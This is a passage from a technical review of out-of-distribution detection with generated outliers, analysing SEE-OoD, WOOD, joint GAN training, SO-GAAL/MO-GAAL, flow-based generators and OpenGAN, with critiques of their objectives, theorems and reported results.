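Unequal costs would give a different score. Song and colleagues suggest that a road sign classifier could treat a crosswalk sign as closer to a stop sign than to a highway sign, but they use equal costs in all their experiments. Wang and colleagues also tried costs that depend on the prediction, which give the score $1 - \sum_k p_k(x)^2$. They found no significant difference in detection, and they recommend this version for large numbers of classes because it took 0.0035 seconds to compute in their test instead of 0.0307.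 However, they timed a general iterative solver, and neither formula needs one.

WOOD's loss is the usual cross-entropy minus $\beta$ times the average score of the training outliers. It resembles the confidence loss, with the Wasserstein score in place of the KL divergence, but the Wasserstein score has a much smaller gradient for outliers that the classifier is very confident about. In the earlier example, where the classifier gives one of ten classes a probability of 99.91%, the gradient with respect to the largest logit is 0.0009 for the Wasserstein score and 0.90 for the KL divergence. WOOD may therefore be slow to correct its most confident mistakes.

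The ideal solution also differs. For separable classes and a fixed source of outliers with density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, the ideal largest probability is $p_{\text{in}}(x)/(\beta\,p_{\text{out}}(x))$, clipped to between $1/K$ and 1. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. With ten classes, the ideal classifier is then fully confident wherever familiar images are at least a tenth as dense as outliers, and fully unsure where they are less than a hundredth as dense. All images for which the formula exceeds 1 get the same score, so $\beta$ can affect the region at 95% acceptance, which it could not do with the confidence loss.

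WOOD performed very well when its training and test outliers came from the same collection. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way rejected 99.95% of house-number images while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84.1% for ODIN. Wang and colleagues suggest using adversarial training to generate outliers when real ones are hard to collect, and SEE-OoD does something similar.

### The objective and the training steps

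SEE-OoD's objective adds a third term to WOOD's loss, for generated images. With $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $P_{\text{out}}$ for the distribution of the real outliers, it is

$$\min_\theta \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}[-\log p_y(x)] - \beta_{\text{OoD}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}[S(x)] + \beta_z\,\mathbb{E}_z[S(G(z))]$$

Joint training needs three networks, but SEE-OoD needs only two because the classifier also serves as the discriminator. Each cycle of training has two stages:

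1. The classifier takes $n_d$ steps. For each step, it receives a batch of labelled familiar images, a batch of real outliers and a batch of generated images. A gradient step lowers the whole objective.
2. The generator takes $n_g$ steps. For each step, it turns new noise into images, and a gradient step raises their average score. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

For real images, Song and colleagues set $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ to 0.1, $\beta_z$ to 0.001, and both $n_d$ and $n_g$ to 1. They trained for 16 epochs and typically used batches of 64 familiar images, 32 real outliers and 64 generated images.

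The generator receives no real images of either kind, so it learns only from the classifier's score. Nothing in its loss makes the images look realistic or resemble the observed outliers. Song and colleagues consider this an advantage because it leaves the generator free to explore. The loss also has no term that keeps the samples apart, so it does not discourage mode collapse.

### How the signs compare with the explanation

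The signs in the objective determine what each network does to the scores:

| Network | Familiar images | Real outliers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (lowers the objective) | Raises the probability of the correct class | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Generator (raises the objective) | No effect | No effect | Raises the score |

Suppose the classifier's largest probability is 40% for both a real outlier and a generated image, so both score 0.6. The classifier's update pushes the real outlier's score towards 0.9 and the generated image's score towards 0, which makes the classifier more confident about the generated image. In joint training, by contrast, the classifier learns to be unsure about generated images.

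The objective follows the pattern of an ordinary GAN, with real outliers in place of real data. The classifier learns to give real outliers higher scores than generated images, and the generator learns to produce images that score as highly as real outliers.

Song and colleagues explain the method differently. They say the generator explores the space of possible outliers, and the classifier learns to give high scores to the regions the generator has visited. This would widen the rejection region, but the third term trains the classifier to do the opposite. The signs in the published algorithm match those in the objective, so this discrepancy is unlikely to come from a misprint in one formula.

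One passage in the appendix does fit their account. In it, they rewrite the objective in a more general form, replacing the score of a generated image with the largest entry of the vector $1 - p(x)$. This entry is one minus the *smallest* class probability, so lowering it makes the prediction more even. They present the two forms as equivalent, but the forms push the classifier in opposite directions on generated images. The explanation and the results would be easier to reconcile if the code behind the experiments trained the classifier to be unsure about generated images, but the published algorithm does not indicate this.

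### What the theorems say

Song and colleagues present three theorems, which they say are meant to give intuition about the training. They note that the ideal solutions are attainable only with very large networks.

The first theorem assumes that the classifier is fixed and the generator can be any function. The best generator's images then have an average score at least as high as that of the real outliers. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a generator that can produce anything could copy the real outliers. The theorem doesn't imply that the high-scoring images are outliers, since a familiar image whose class is unclear can also have a high score.

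The second theorem describes the ideal outcome when both networks can represent any function. The classifier is fully confident and correct on familiar images and fully unsure on real outliers, and the generator produces only images that leave the classifier fully unsure. If the classifier's predictions also change by at most $\alpha$ per unit of distance, none of the generated images are in-distribution. A generated image with the maximum score must then be at least $(1 - 1/K)/\alpha$ away from any familiar image with a score of 0. It could be much further away, so the generated images needn't lie near the boundary of the data.

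The third theorem shows that, given enough samples of familiar images, real outliers and generated images, the lowest classifier loss on the samples is close to the lowest loss on the full distributions. A corollary extends this to every generator that appears during training. The theorem compares only the values of the two minima and does not show that alternating gradient steps reach either one, although Song and colleagues conclude that training can achieve the ideal solution.

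The third theorem also requires far more data than the method is meant to need. The required number of samples, including real outliers, grows slightly faster than the number of weights in the classifier. A modern image classifier has at least hundreds of thousands of weights, so the guarantee is not useful for training with eight outliers per class. The theorem also assumes that every part of the loss is bounded, but cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

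### Why the second theorem needs a condition

The second theorem is false for some values of the two weights. To see this, suppose that the generator can produce any image. Its best response to a given classifier is to produce only the image with the highest score anywhere, $S_{\max}$. This is at least as high as the average score of the real outliers, $\bar{S}_{\text{out}}$. With $C$ for the cross-entropy on familiar images, the classifier's total loss is therefore

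$$C - \beta_{\text{OoD}}\bar{S}_{\text{out}} + \beta_z S_{\max} \;\ge\; C + (\beta_z - \beta_{\text{OoD}})\,\bar{S}_{\text{out}}$$

If $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ is larger than $\beta_z$, the right-hand side falls as the real outliers' scores rise, so the optimal classifier is fully unsure about them, as the theorem states. But if $\beta_z$ is larger, high scores on the real outliers increase the loss, because they come with high-scoring images that the generator can exploit. A classifier that is fully confident everywhere, including on the outliers, then does better.

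The table compares the two classifiers at the settings Song and colleagues used, assuming ten classes for real images and three for their simulation. Both classifiers label all familiar images correctly, so $C = 0$.

| Setting | $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ | $\beta_z$ | Loss if unsure on real outliers | Loss if confident everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.089 | 0 |
| Simulation, classifier dominant | 1 | 0.001 | −0.67 | 0 |
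| Simulation, generator dominant | 1 | 100 | 66 | 0 |

In the last setting, the classifier that is optimal according to the theorem has a much higher loss than the other one. A continuous classifier cannot be confident everywhere, since its predictions must pass through a tie between two classes somewhere. But if its score never exceeds 0.5, the score of a two-way tie, its loss can be as low as 49.5, still well below 66.

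The proof in the appendix omits this condition because it treats the generator's term as a constant. It first derives the best generator's score against the ideal classifier, $1 - 1/K$, then substitutes this value into the objective and minimises the rest over the classifier. However, the score that the generator can reach depends on the classifier, so the term changes with it.

The theorem describes the classifier correctly for the settings used on real images, but it still doesn't explain why the rejection region would extend beyond the observed outliers. Once the classifier is fully unsure about the real outliers, $S_{\max}$ is at its highest possible value, and scores elsewhere don't affect the loss. One classifier could be unsure only about the observed kinds of outlier and confident about everything else, while another could be unsure about everything outside the familiar data. With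 the settings for real images, both would have a loss of −0.089.

If SEE-OoD produces a wider region than WOOD, the reason must therefore lie in how training proceeds. The networks are finite, so an update that changes one image's score also changes the scores of others, and the generator keeps changing along with the classifier. These effects could widen the region, but the theorems do not show that they do.

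### A simulation with two outliers

Song and colleagues illustrate the method with points in a plane. The familiar data form three round clusters with a standard deviation of 0.3, centred at $(4, 3)$, $(3, 5)$ and $(3, 1)$. The outliers form a similar cluster around $(1.5, 6)$, about six standard deviations from the nearest familiar centre. Training used 1,000 points from each familiar cluster but only two outliers.

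Song and colleagues compared WOOD with two versions of SEE-OoD. In the first, the classifier was dominant, with a $\beta_z$ of 0.001 and two classifier steps for each generator step. The classifier gave high scores only near the two training outliers, but the rejection region around them was larger than WOOD's. They interpret this version as WOOD with extra outliers generated close to the real ones.

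The generator dominated in the second version, which set $\beta_z$ to 100, gave the generator three steps for each classifier step and raised its learning rate tenfold. The generated points ended up far from the real outliers, and the rejection region was again larger than WOOD's. The second theorem also fails in this setting. The classifier with the lowest loss here is less unsure about the outliers, so the objective cannot favour a wide region of high scores. That region seems more like a temporary stage of training.

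All three classifiers rejected every test outlier, so the simulation shows a difference in the shape of the region but not in the rejection rate. WOOD's learning rate was ten times that of the SEE-OoD classifiers, which may also have contributed to the difference.

Song and colleagues warn that the balance between the networks is hard to control on real data and that the best settings often depend on the dataset. On real data, a larger $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ does not necessarily make the classifier dominant. One reason may be that the generator trains with Adam, which rescales gradients and so largely cancels the effect of a small $\beta_z$ on the generator. A small $\beta_z$ still limits how much the generated images affect the classifier.

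### Results when every kind of outlier appears in training

The main experiments split a single dataset into familiar classes and outliers. For FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the outliers were bags and ankle boots, and the other eight classes were familiar. For SVHN, the outliers were the digits 8 and 9. This is harder than separating two datasets, because outliers can look similar to familiar classes, as ankle boots do to trainers.

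All methods used a DenseNet, a standard convolutional network. The main rivals were WOOD and energy fine-tuning, which applies energy-based outlier training to an already trained classifier. The rates for WOOD and SEE-OoD are averages of three runs. The table gives outlier rejection rates at 95% acceptance when both outlier classes appeared in training:

| Training outliers per class | FashionMNIST: energy fine-tuning | FashionMNIST: WOOD | FashionMNIST: SEE-OoD | SVHN: energy fine-tuning | SVHN: WOOD | SVHN: SEE-OoD |
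|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.3% | 72.3% | 79.4% | 81.5% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| 8 | 84.8% | 78.3% | 99.9% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 95.5% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 100.0% | 91.2% | 86.7% | 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 98.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% |

On FashionMNIST, SEE-OoD did better with eight outliers per class than both rivals did with 4,096. According to the paper's main text, its rate with eight was 100%, and the rivals could not match it with 8,192 per class. The appendix instead lists a rate of 99.85% and a largest training set of 4,096 per class, or 8,192 in total. The conclusion is the same with either set of figures.

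The advantage depends on having more than a very few outliers. On SVHN with four outliers per class, SEE-OoD rejected 59.0%, with an average deviation of 6.6 percentage points between runs. Energy fine-tuning rejected 81.5%, and even the energy score of an ordinary classifier, which needs no training outliers, rejected 72.7%. At 99% acceptance, SEE-OoD also fell behind both rivals on FashionMNIST with four outliers per class. These results contradict the claim in the paper's appendix that the method is guaranteed to improve detection whatever balance the two networks reach.

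Joint training, which uses no real outliers, rejected only 41.8% of outliers on FashionMNIST and 34.4% on SVHN. An ordinary classifier with the energy score did better on both. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the outliers, joint training with a DenseNet failed to converge. Song and colleagues suspect that the classifier and the GAN were poorly matched in capacity.

Other tests were too easy to separate the methods well. With MNIST as the familiar data and FashionMNIST as the outliers, all three methods that train on outliers rejected at least 99.99% of them when trained on four examples per class. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, SEE-OoD rejected 99.1% of outliers after training on four house numbers for each digit, compared with 98.7% for energy fine-tuning and 95.8% for WOOD.

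### Results when one class of outlier is unseen

A second set of experiments tested whether the classifier could reject outliers of a kind that it had not trained on. Training included bags but no ankle boots for FashionMNIST, and the digit 8 but not 9 for SVHN. The test images included both outlier classes, so the rates combine familiar and new kinds of outlier:

| Training outliers | FashionMNIST: energy fine-tuning | FashionMNIST: WOOD | FashionMNIST: SEE-OoD | SVHN: energy fine-tuning | SVHN: WOOD | SVHN: SEE-OoD |
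|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.4% | 50.1% | 48.3% | 75.8% | 52.0% | 46.4% |
| 8 | 70.1% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 79.8% | 57.1% | 42.7% |
| 16 | 71.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 81.6% | 64.1% | 84.6% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 65.9% | 98.8% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| 512 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 100.0% | 91.8% | 84.3% | 100.0% |
| 4,096 | 70.3% | 66.2% | 99.2% | 91.2% | 88.1% | 100.0% |

On SVHN, SEE-OoD rejected nearly all outliers once it had at least 64 training examples. Song and colleagues report that WOOD levelled off at about 85% and energy fine-tuning at about 91%, although WOOD was still improving slowly and reached 88.1%. On FashionMNIST, extra pictures of bags barely helped energy fine-tuning, presumably because they contain little information about boots.

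The FashionMNIST test set contains 1,000 bags and 1,000 boots, so the combined rejection rate gives a lower limit for boots alone. With 4,096 training bags, WOOD rejected 66.2% of the combined set, which would include about 32% of boots if it rejected every bag. With 16 training bags, SEE-OoD rejected 98.0% of the combined set, including at least 96% of boots.

With very few training outliers, however, SEE-OoD did badly. It had the lowest rate of the three methods on both datasets with four outliers, and on SVHN with eight. Its rate with eight on SVHN was 42.7%, far below the 72.7% that the energy score achieved without any outlier training.

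Results also varied between runs, especially at stricter thresholds. At 99% acceptance with 32 training bags, SEE-OoD's rejection rate on FashionMNIST averaged 86.8%, with an average deviation of 9.7 points. No run can exceed 100%, so one of the three runs must have rejected only about 72%. More outliers did not always help. On FashionMNIST, the average fell from 100% with 1,024 training bags to 99.1% with 2,048.

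### How much the experiments show about the generator

Some results are surprisingly good. After training on 512 bags and no boots, SEE-OoD rejected all 2,000 bags and boots in the FashionMNIST test set at 99% acceptance, in all three runs, even though boots resemble trainers. WOOD, trained on 4,096 examples of each, missed about 23.

The small weight of the generated images makes this harder to explain. With $\beta_z = 0.001$, their term can add at most 0.0009 to the classifier's loss, and according to the published objective it pushes the classifier towards confidence. Setting $\beta_z$ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would help test the generator's effect, but Song and colleagues report no such run. WOOD used the same weight for real outliers, but it trained for 100 epochs instead of 16, with 10 outliers in each batch instead of the 32 that SEE-OoD used on FashionMNIST. Comparing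 the two methods therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the generator.

The evidence for generalisation is also narrow. Each test held out one class from the same dataset of small images that supplied the training outliers. Unlike Bitterwolf and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not train on one collection of outliers and test on another. They also did not use larger images. They chose SEE-OoD's settings using intuition from the simulation rather than a systematic search, and the batch sizes and learning rates differ between experiments. They state that all methods classified familiar images accurately but give no figures.

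Training on outliers may also have drawbacks that these tests could not reveal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure to one trained normally. Outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks of unfamiliar classes, but the classifier generalised less well when familiar classes changed in appearance. The paper argues that such a classifier is still misspecified because it can only assign images to the known classes. SEE-OoD's classifier has the same limitation, and Song and colleagues did not test it on altered images of familiar classes.

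There seems to be no independent replication of SEE-OoD, although later papers may have included it as a baseline. A useful replication would run the published algorithm with and without the generator, and would test both a positive and a negative sign on the classifier's loss term for generated images.

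## Training dynamics: coverage, collapse and when to stop

A generator's loss determines which samples it is trained to produce, but the classifier learns from the samples it receives during training. As these samples move, the rejection region changes. The region may be good only temporarily, after the samples reach the edge of the data and before they cluster together or move into the data.

### From scattered samples to collapse

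Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) plotted this process in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* for SO-GAAL, a one-class detector. SO-GAAL is essentially an ordinary GAN whose discriminator provides the score. In their low-dimensional example, the generated points were scattered over the whole space for the first 100 iterations, and the AUROC was 100%. Over the next 100, the discriminator's boundary came to fit the data well. The generated points then crowded into or near one part of the data, and the AUROC fell sharply. Familiar points there had more generated points around them than real outliers did, so the discriminator scored them as less familiar.

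Liu and colleagues warn that a generator with S-shaped activation functions and default initial weights may start with its samples clumped in the middle of the space, and that the clump may then move to the data without spreading out. They used ReLU units and random orthogonal initial weights so that the samples would approach the data from all over the space.

The earlier one-dimensional example shows how each stage affects the region. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the generator paused at each stage and an ideal detector adapted fully, the regions at 95% acceptance would be:

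| Stage | Generated samples | Acceptance region |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Bell curve around 0, standard deviation 10 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| Surrounding the data | Half around −3 and half around 3, standard deviation 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| Covering one side | All around 3, standard deviation 1 | Everything below 1.64 |
| Copying the data | Around 0, standard deviation 1 | Undetermined, as every input gets the same score |
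| Crowded inside the data | Around 1, standard deviation 0.5 | Everything except about 1.2 to 1.5 |

In the last row, the detector rejects ordinary inputs and accepts −1,000. Scattered samples work well in this example because one dimension is easy to fill. Scattered images would almost never fall near the data, so they would do little to determine the boundary there.

Accuracy on the known classes may fall only late in this process. Suppose that generated images are nine times as dense as real ones around some of the 7s in a digit dataset. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal classifier trained with the confidence loss gives the correct class a probability of 19% and each of the others 9%, so its label is still right even though its confidence is very low. A real network is likely to make mistakes when the margin is this small. With a reject class, the ideal classifier gives that class a probability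 of 90%, so it rejects these 7s unless the system chooses a label from the known classes only.

### Why convergence is not guaranteed

The discriminator's updates raise the joint training objective, so it can keep going up and down even if the other two networks' updates always lower it. This undermines Lee and colleagues' argument that joint training must converge because the objective keeps falling.

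A game with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let $f(x, y) = xy$, where one player changes $x$ to lower the product and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $(0, 0)$, where neither player can gain by moving. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding these gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

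Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium. If they start at $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from it is 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000.

Joint training updates its networks in turn, so in the example the second player responds to the new value of $x$, with $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ then stays constant, and the players move around an ellipse. With the same start and step size, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03. In each round, the first player lowers the product by $\eta y_t^2$ and the second raises it by $\eta x_{t+1}^2$.

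Other games converge. With $f(x, y) = xy + x^2/2 - y^2/2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each simultaneous step brings the players about 9% closer to the equilibrium. Joint training might behave like either game, or like neither, and we can't tell which from the argument about a falling objective.

A run that appears stable may not have converged. Lee and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and reduced the learning rate at epoch 60, which makes the networks' updates smaller whether or not they are near an equilibrium. Pang and colleagues cite a study of adversarially trained one-class detectors whose performance could fluctuate drastically between training steps. Convergence may also be undesirable. SO-GAAL's accuracy fell as its networks approached equilibrium, and in the ideal case the joint objective favours a generator that copies at least part of the data.

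### Why the samples cover only part of the boundary

When Vernekar and colleagues used joint training from scratch, the generated samples covered only part of the boundary. The two-dimensional test by Lee and colleagues was easier for the generator because it was guided by a fixed classifier already trained on nearby outliers.

This classifier had learned to be unsure outside the two clouds of points, so the KL term was close to zero there and rose steeply towards the centre of each cloud. The discriminator pulled the samples inwards until the rising KL term stopped them. The KL term at any given point did not change, so the generator only had to adapt to changes in the discriminator.

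At the start of joint training from scratch, a two-class classifier has seen no outliers and is typically unsure only in a strip between the classes, so the KL term pushes the generator to place samples there. The classifier then learns to be unsure wherever the samples are, which lowers the KL term there and weakens the push to place samples elsewhere. This feedback could explain the partial coverage that Vernekar and colleagues reported, although they did not test it. Their evidence is a single plot with no measure of coverage, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

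### Forgetting and replay

Joint training gives the classifier newly generated images at every step and does not reuse old ones. If the generated images move from one side of the real data to the other, nothing in the loss keeps the classifier's confidence low on the side they left. Training on real images continues to raise its confidence, and the increase can spread to nearby inputs. The classifier may therefore go back to accepting inputs in an area it had learned to reject.

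The generator's loss affects whether the classifier can relearn to reject an area it has forgotten. ConfGAN trains its generator to produce images that the classifier labels with high confidence, so the generator may return to that area, and the two networks may keep cycling around the data. In joint training, the KL term steers the generator away from high-confidence images, so the gap in the rejection region may remain.

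One possible remedy is replay, which stores some earlier samples and mixes them into each new batch. An ideal classifier would then learn from a mixture of the generator's past distributions. Suppose the samples in the one-dimensional example alternate between $-3$ and $3$. Training only on current samples leaves the acceptance region open on one side, while replaying equal numbers from both positions bounds it between $-1.96$ and $1.96$.

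Replay can also preserve mistakes, because images stored while the generator was copying the data would keep lowering the classifier's confidence on real ones. Removing stored images that are very close to real ones might help, but a crude distance measure could also remove useful boundary samples. Replay is a plausible remedy for forgetting here, but none of the experiments described so far tests it.

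### Spread terms

A term that keeps samples apart can prevent collapse, at least in two dimensions, where BDSG's samples collapsed without its scattering term. However, different spread terms favor different arrangements of samples, and a good value for one of these terms does not always mean good coverage.

The pull-away term, which Lee and colleagues tried with joint training, compares samples' directions from the origin and ignores their distances. In a plane, it has exactly the same value for points spaced evenly on a ring around the origin as for two equal clumps at right angles to each other. Because it squares the cosine of the angle between samples, it also treats opposite directions as identical.

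The spread term had mixed effects on images. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, adding it raised the AUROC from 66.8% to 69.5% but removed the gain in the rejection rate. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 81.4% to 80.6%. Spread terms also don't remove the need for tuning, which Fence GAN required even for a single round cluster.

### Several generators

To prevent collapse, Liu and colleagues extended SO-GAAL to MO-GAAL, which uses several generators with one discriminator. In each round, MO-GAAL sorts the real points by discriminator score and divides them into equal groups, one per generator. Each generator learns to produce samples whose score matches the lowest score in its group. These targets are similar to Fence GAN's target score $\alpha$, but they differ between generators and change during training. MO-GAAL also produces more samples for groups where the data are less concentrated.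 Otherwise, the generators could together copy the data exactly, and the discriminator would give every point a score of one half.

They tested both methods on 14 datasets of numerical records, with between 8 and 5,408 variables, and included a detector trained against uniform random points. The table gives AUROC, with averages calculated from their published results:

| Training outliers | All 14 datasets | Breast tumours (WDBC) | The other 13 datasets |
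|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random points | 70% | 95% | 68% |
| One generator (SO-GAAL) | 71% | 3% | 76% |
| Ten generators (MO-GAAL) | 85% | 96% | 84% |

On average, a single generator was hardly better than random points. Much of this is due to WDBC, where SO-GAAL scored malignant tumours as more normal than benign ones almost every time. Random points worked well on the same data, so the adversarial training seems to have caused the failure. Using several generators avoided it and helped on most of the other datasets. In a separate test, the average rose from about 70% with one generator to 84% as more were added, then levelled off.

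These results may not carry over to image classifiers. The detectors had no known classes to recognise, and their training data included the unlabelled outliers they had to find. MO-GAAL was not significantly better than scoring points by distance to their nearest neighbours, with settings chosen for each dataset. Using a separate generator for each known class in an image classifier is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

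### A normalizing flow instead of a GAN

Another approach is to replace the GAN with a model that is less likely to miss parts of the data. Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, trained a classifier together with a normalizing flow, an invertible network like the one in BDSG, which serves as the generator. With $p_R$ for the flow's density, its loss is

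$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[-\log p_R(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_R}[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))]$$

The first term falls as the flow gives real images a higher density, and the second pushes the flow's samples towards images the classifier is unsure about. The classifier uses the ordinary confidence loss, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

This setup has no discriminator, so both networks lower the same total of cross-entropy, KL divergence and the flow's first term. The convergence argument that fails for the GAN therefore nearly works here. The total must settle at some value if the steps are small, each update uses the whole dataset, and the flow's density is bounded. But this doesn't guarantee that the samples end up in useful places.

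The first term also penalizes the flow for missing part of the data. If the flow gave a tenth of the images only a millionth of their proper density, the average loss would rise by about 1.4, and the loss would grow without limit as that density approached zero. However, this penalty does not make the flow cover the boundary of the data. The first term is lowest when the flow copies the data, so samples outside the data must come from the KL term or from the flow's inability to fit the data exactly.

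Grcić and colleagues tested the method with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the same type of VGG network that Lee and colleagues used. The table compares their results with those published for joint training:

| Test outliers | Rejection rate: GAN baseline | Rejection rate: joint training | Rejection rate: flow | AUROC: joint training | AUROC: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 26.8% | 39.1% | 46.5% | 75.1% | 87.5% |
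| TinyImageNet (objects) | 28.1% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 12.7% | 25.4% | 14.8% | 66.8% | 83.0% |

They conclude that the flow is better than the GAN on every measure, but they may have compared it with the wrong version of the GAN. The 80.27% accuracy they list for the GAN baseline is the figure Lee and colleagues report for their control with an ordinary GAN. Lee and colleagues' joint training reached 81.39%. Compared with joint training, the flow has a higher AUROC for all three sets of outliers but a higher rejection rate only for scenes.

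The comparison is still slightly uneven. Grcić and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1 without using outliers to tune it, whereas joint training could be tuned on 1,000 examples from each test set. On the other hand, their classifier had an accuracy of 86.0%, and a better classifier may reject more outliers regardless of the generator. They chose a flow partly for its coverage but did not measure how well its samples covered the boundary.

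They also applied the method to segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. They pasted generated patches into street scenes and trained the network to be unsure about them. On a test of finding unfamiliar objects on roads, average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 3.9% with no outliers in training, 4.9% with patches of Gaussian noise and 6.8% with patches from the flow. Dividing the logits by 10 before calculating the score raised the flow's result to 16.5%, a larger gain than from replacing noise with the flow. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) also trains a flow with a segmentation network, and tries a version in which the network's outlier-detection losses guide the flow directly.

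### Checking a run and deciding when to stop

Training losses alone reveal little about coverage, since a low KL term may only mean that the samples have gathered in one place where the classifier is unsure. Four other checks can help, none of which needs real outliers:

- **Accuracy and confidence on held-out familiar images.** A fall in average confidence can show that samples are entering the data before accuracy drops.
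- **Distance from the data.** This is the distance from each generated image to the nearest training image. If it is similar for held-out real images, the generated ones may lie inside the data. Features from a fixed network are likely to give more meaningful distances than pixels.
- **Diversity.** The average distance between samples can be high even if they form two tight clumps, so it also helps to count how many known classes have generated images nearby.
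- **Scores on old samples.** The developer can store samples every few epochs without training on them again. If the share rejected at 95% acceptance falls, the classifier may be forgetting.

A generator can do well on all four checks and still miss the kinds of outlier that the classifier meets in use.

Liu and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to choose when to stop training SO-GAAL without prior information. They stop training the generators when the generators' losses level off, then continue training the discriminator until its weights barely change. *Generative Subspace Adversarial Active Learning for Outlier Detection in Multiple Views* (2024) also freezes the generator before a final stage of detector training. Freezing the generator gives the detector a stable set of outliers to learn from, but it cannot repair poor coverage. SO-GAAL's result on breast tumours shows that the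 generator may not be ready when its losses level off.

A more cautious approach is to save the networks regularly and discard versions that have become clearly less confident on familiar images or clearly worse at rejecting old samples. From the remaining versions, the developer could choose one whose samples are varied and close to the data. This is plausible, but the experiments described so far do not test it, and the developer would have to judge how large a drop in confidence is acceptable.

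Another option is to use one of the known classes as artificial validation outliers. With ten classes, a developer could train on nine, use the tenth to choose the number of epochs, and then retrain on all ten. This assumes that the samples reach the boundary after about the same number of epochs in both runs, which is doubtful if training is unstable. Real outliers can provide a more direct check, and OpenGAN, which the next section describes, uses them to choose among saved discriminators. However, this favours discriminators that reject the kinds of outlier in the validation set.

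## Generating features, and newer ways to synthesise outliers

Most of the generators described so far produce images, which is hard to do well, especially at larger sizes. Some methods make the task easier by generating features instead, which are the numbers a classifier computes from an image. Others replace the adversarial generator with a sampling rule or a pretrained image model.

### Features in place of pixels

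A classifier's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, has 512 of them, while a 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values, so a generator of features produces 24 times fewer numbers than a generator of these images. Training the classifier has also grouped the images of each class together in feature space, so the generator does not need to learn what makes a picture look realistic.

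The drawback of generating features is that they leave out some of the information in an image. If a classifier computes the same features for a stroller as for a motorcycle, no detector that uses only those features can tell the two apart. The classifier is trained only to separate the known classes, so it may discard details that would identify an outlier. The choice of layer also matters. In *OpenGAN*, Kong and Ramanan (2021) plotted the outputs of a TinyImageNet classifier in two dimensions and found that outliers overlapped with familiar images in the logits but were better separated in the last hidden layer.

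A generated list of features doesn't have to correspond to any possible image, so some of the training may go into rejecting features that no image would produce.

### How OpenGAN works

OpenGAN adds a GAN to a finished classifier. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the known classes in the usual way, then fix its weights.
2. Compute the features of the training images.
3. Train a generator that turns 64 random numbers into a list of 512 features.
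4. At the same time, train a discriminator to output 1 for the features of familiar images and 0 for generated features. If real outliers are available for training, it also learns to output 0 for those.
5. Save the discriminator at regular intervals, and keep the version that best separates familiar images from real outliers in a validation set.

The discriminator's output is the score, and the original classifier labels the images that the system accepts. The classifier's weights never change, so its predictions for the known classes stay the same, whereas joint training can lower accuracy. The generator and the discriminator take up about 2 megabytes each.

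With $h(x)$ for the features of an image, the objective is

$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(h(x))] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}[\log(1-D(h(x)))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

When $\lambda_o = 0$, this is an ordinary GAN trained on features, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0. It uses real outliers only in the fifth step, to choose a discriminator.

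As in an ordinary GAN, an ideal generator copies the familiar features. The effect of copying depends on whether the discriminator also trains on real outliers. Let $p_{\text{in}}$, $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_G$ now be densities of features. The best discriminator for a fixed generator is

$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}} + \lambda_o\,p_{\text{out}} + \lambda_G\,p_G}$$

If the generator copies the data, $p_G$ equals $p_{\text{in}}$ and this becomes $1/(1 + \lambda_G + \lambda_o\,p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}})$. Without real outliers, the score is the same for every familiar input, so it provides no ranking. If real outliers are included, the discriminator still ranks inputs by the ratio of familiar density to outlier density, and the generator has no effect on the ranking.

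This makes the choice of discriminator critical for OpenGAN-0. Kong and Ramanan tried keeping either the last version or the one with the lowest training error, and neither worked. Over 50 epochs, a discriminator's ability to recognise generated samples did not correlate with its ability to recognise real outliers. Generated samples were also much easier to recognise. One reason may be that the feature generator's last layer limits every value to between −1 and 1, so it cannot copy features outside that range.

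### The effect of each part

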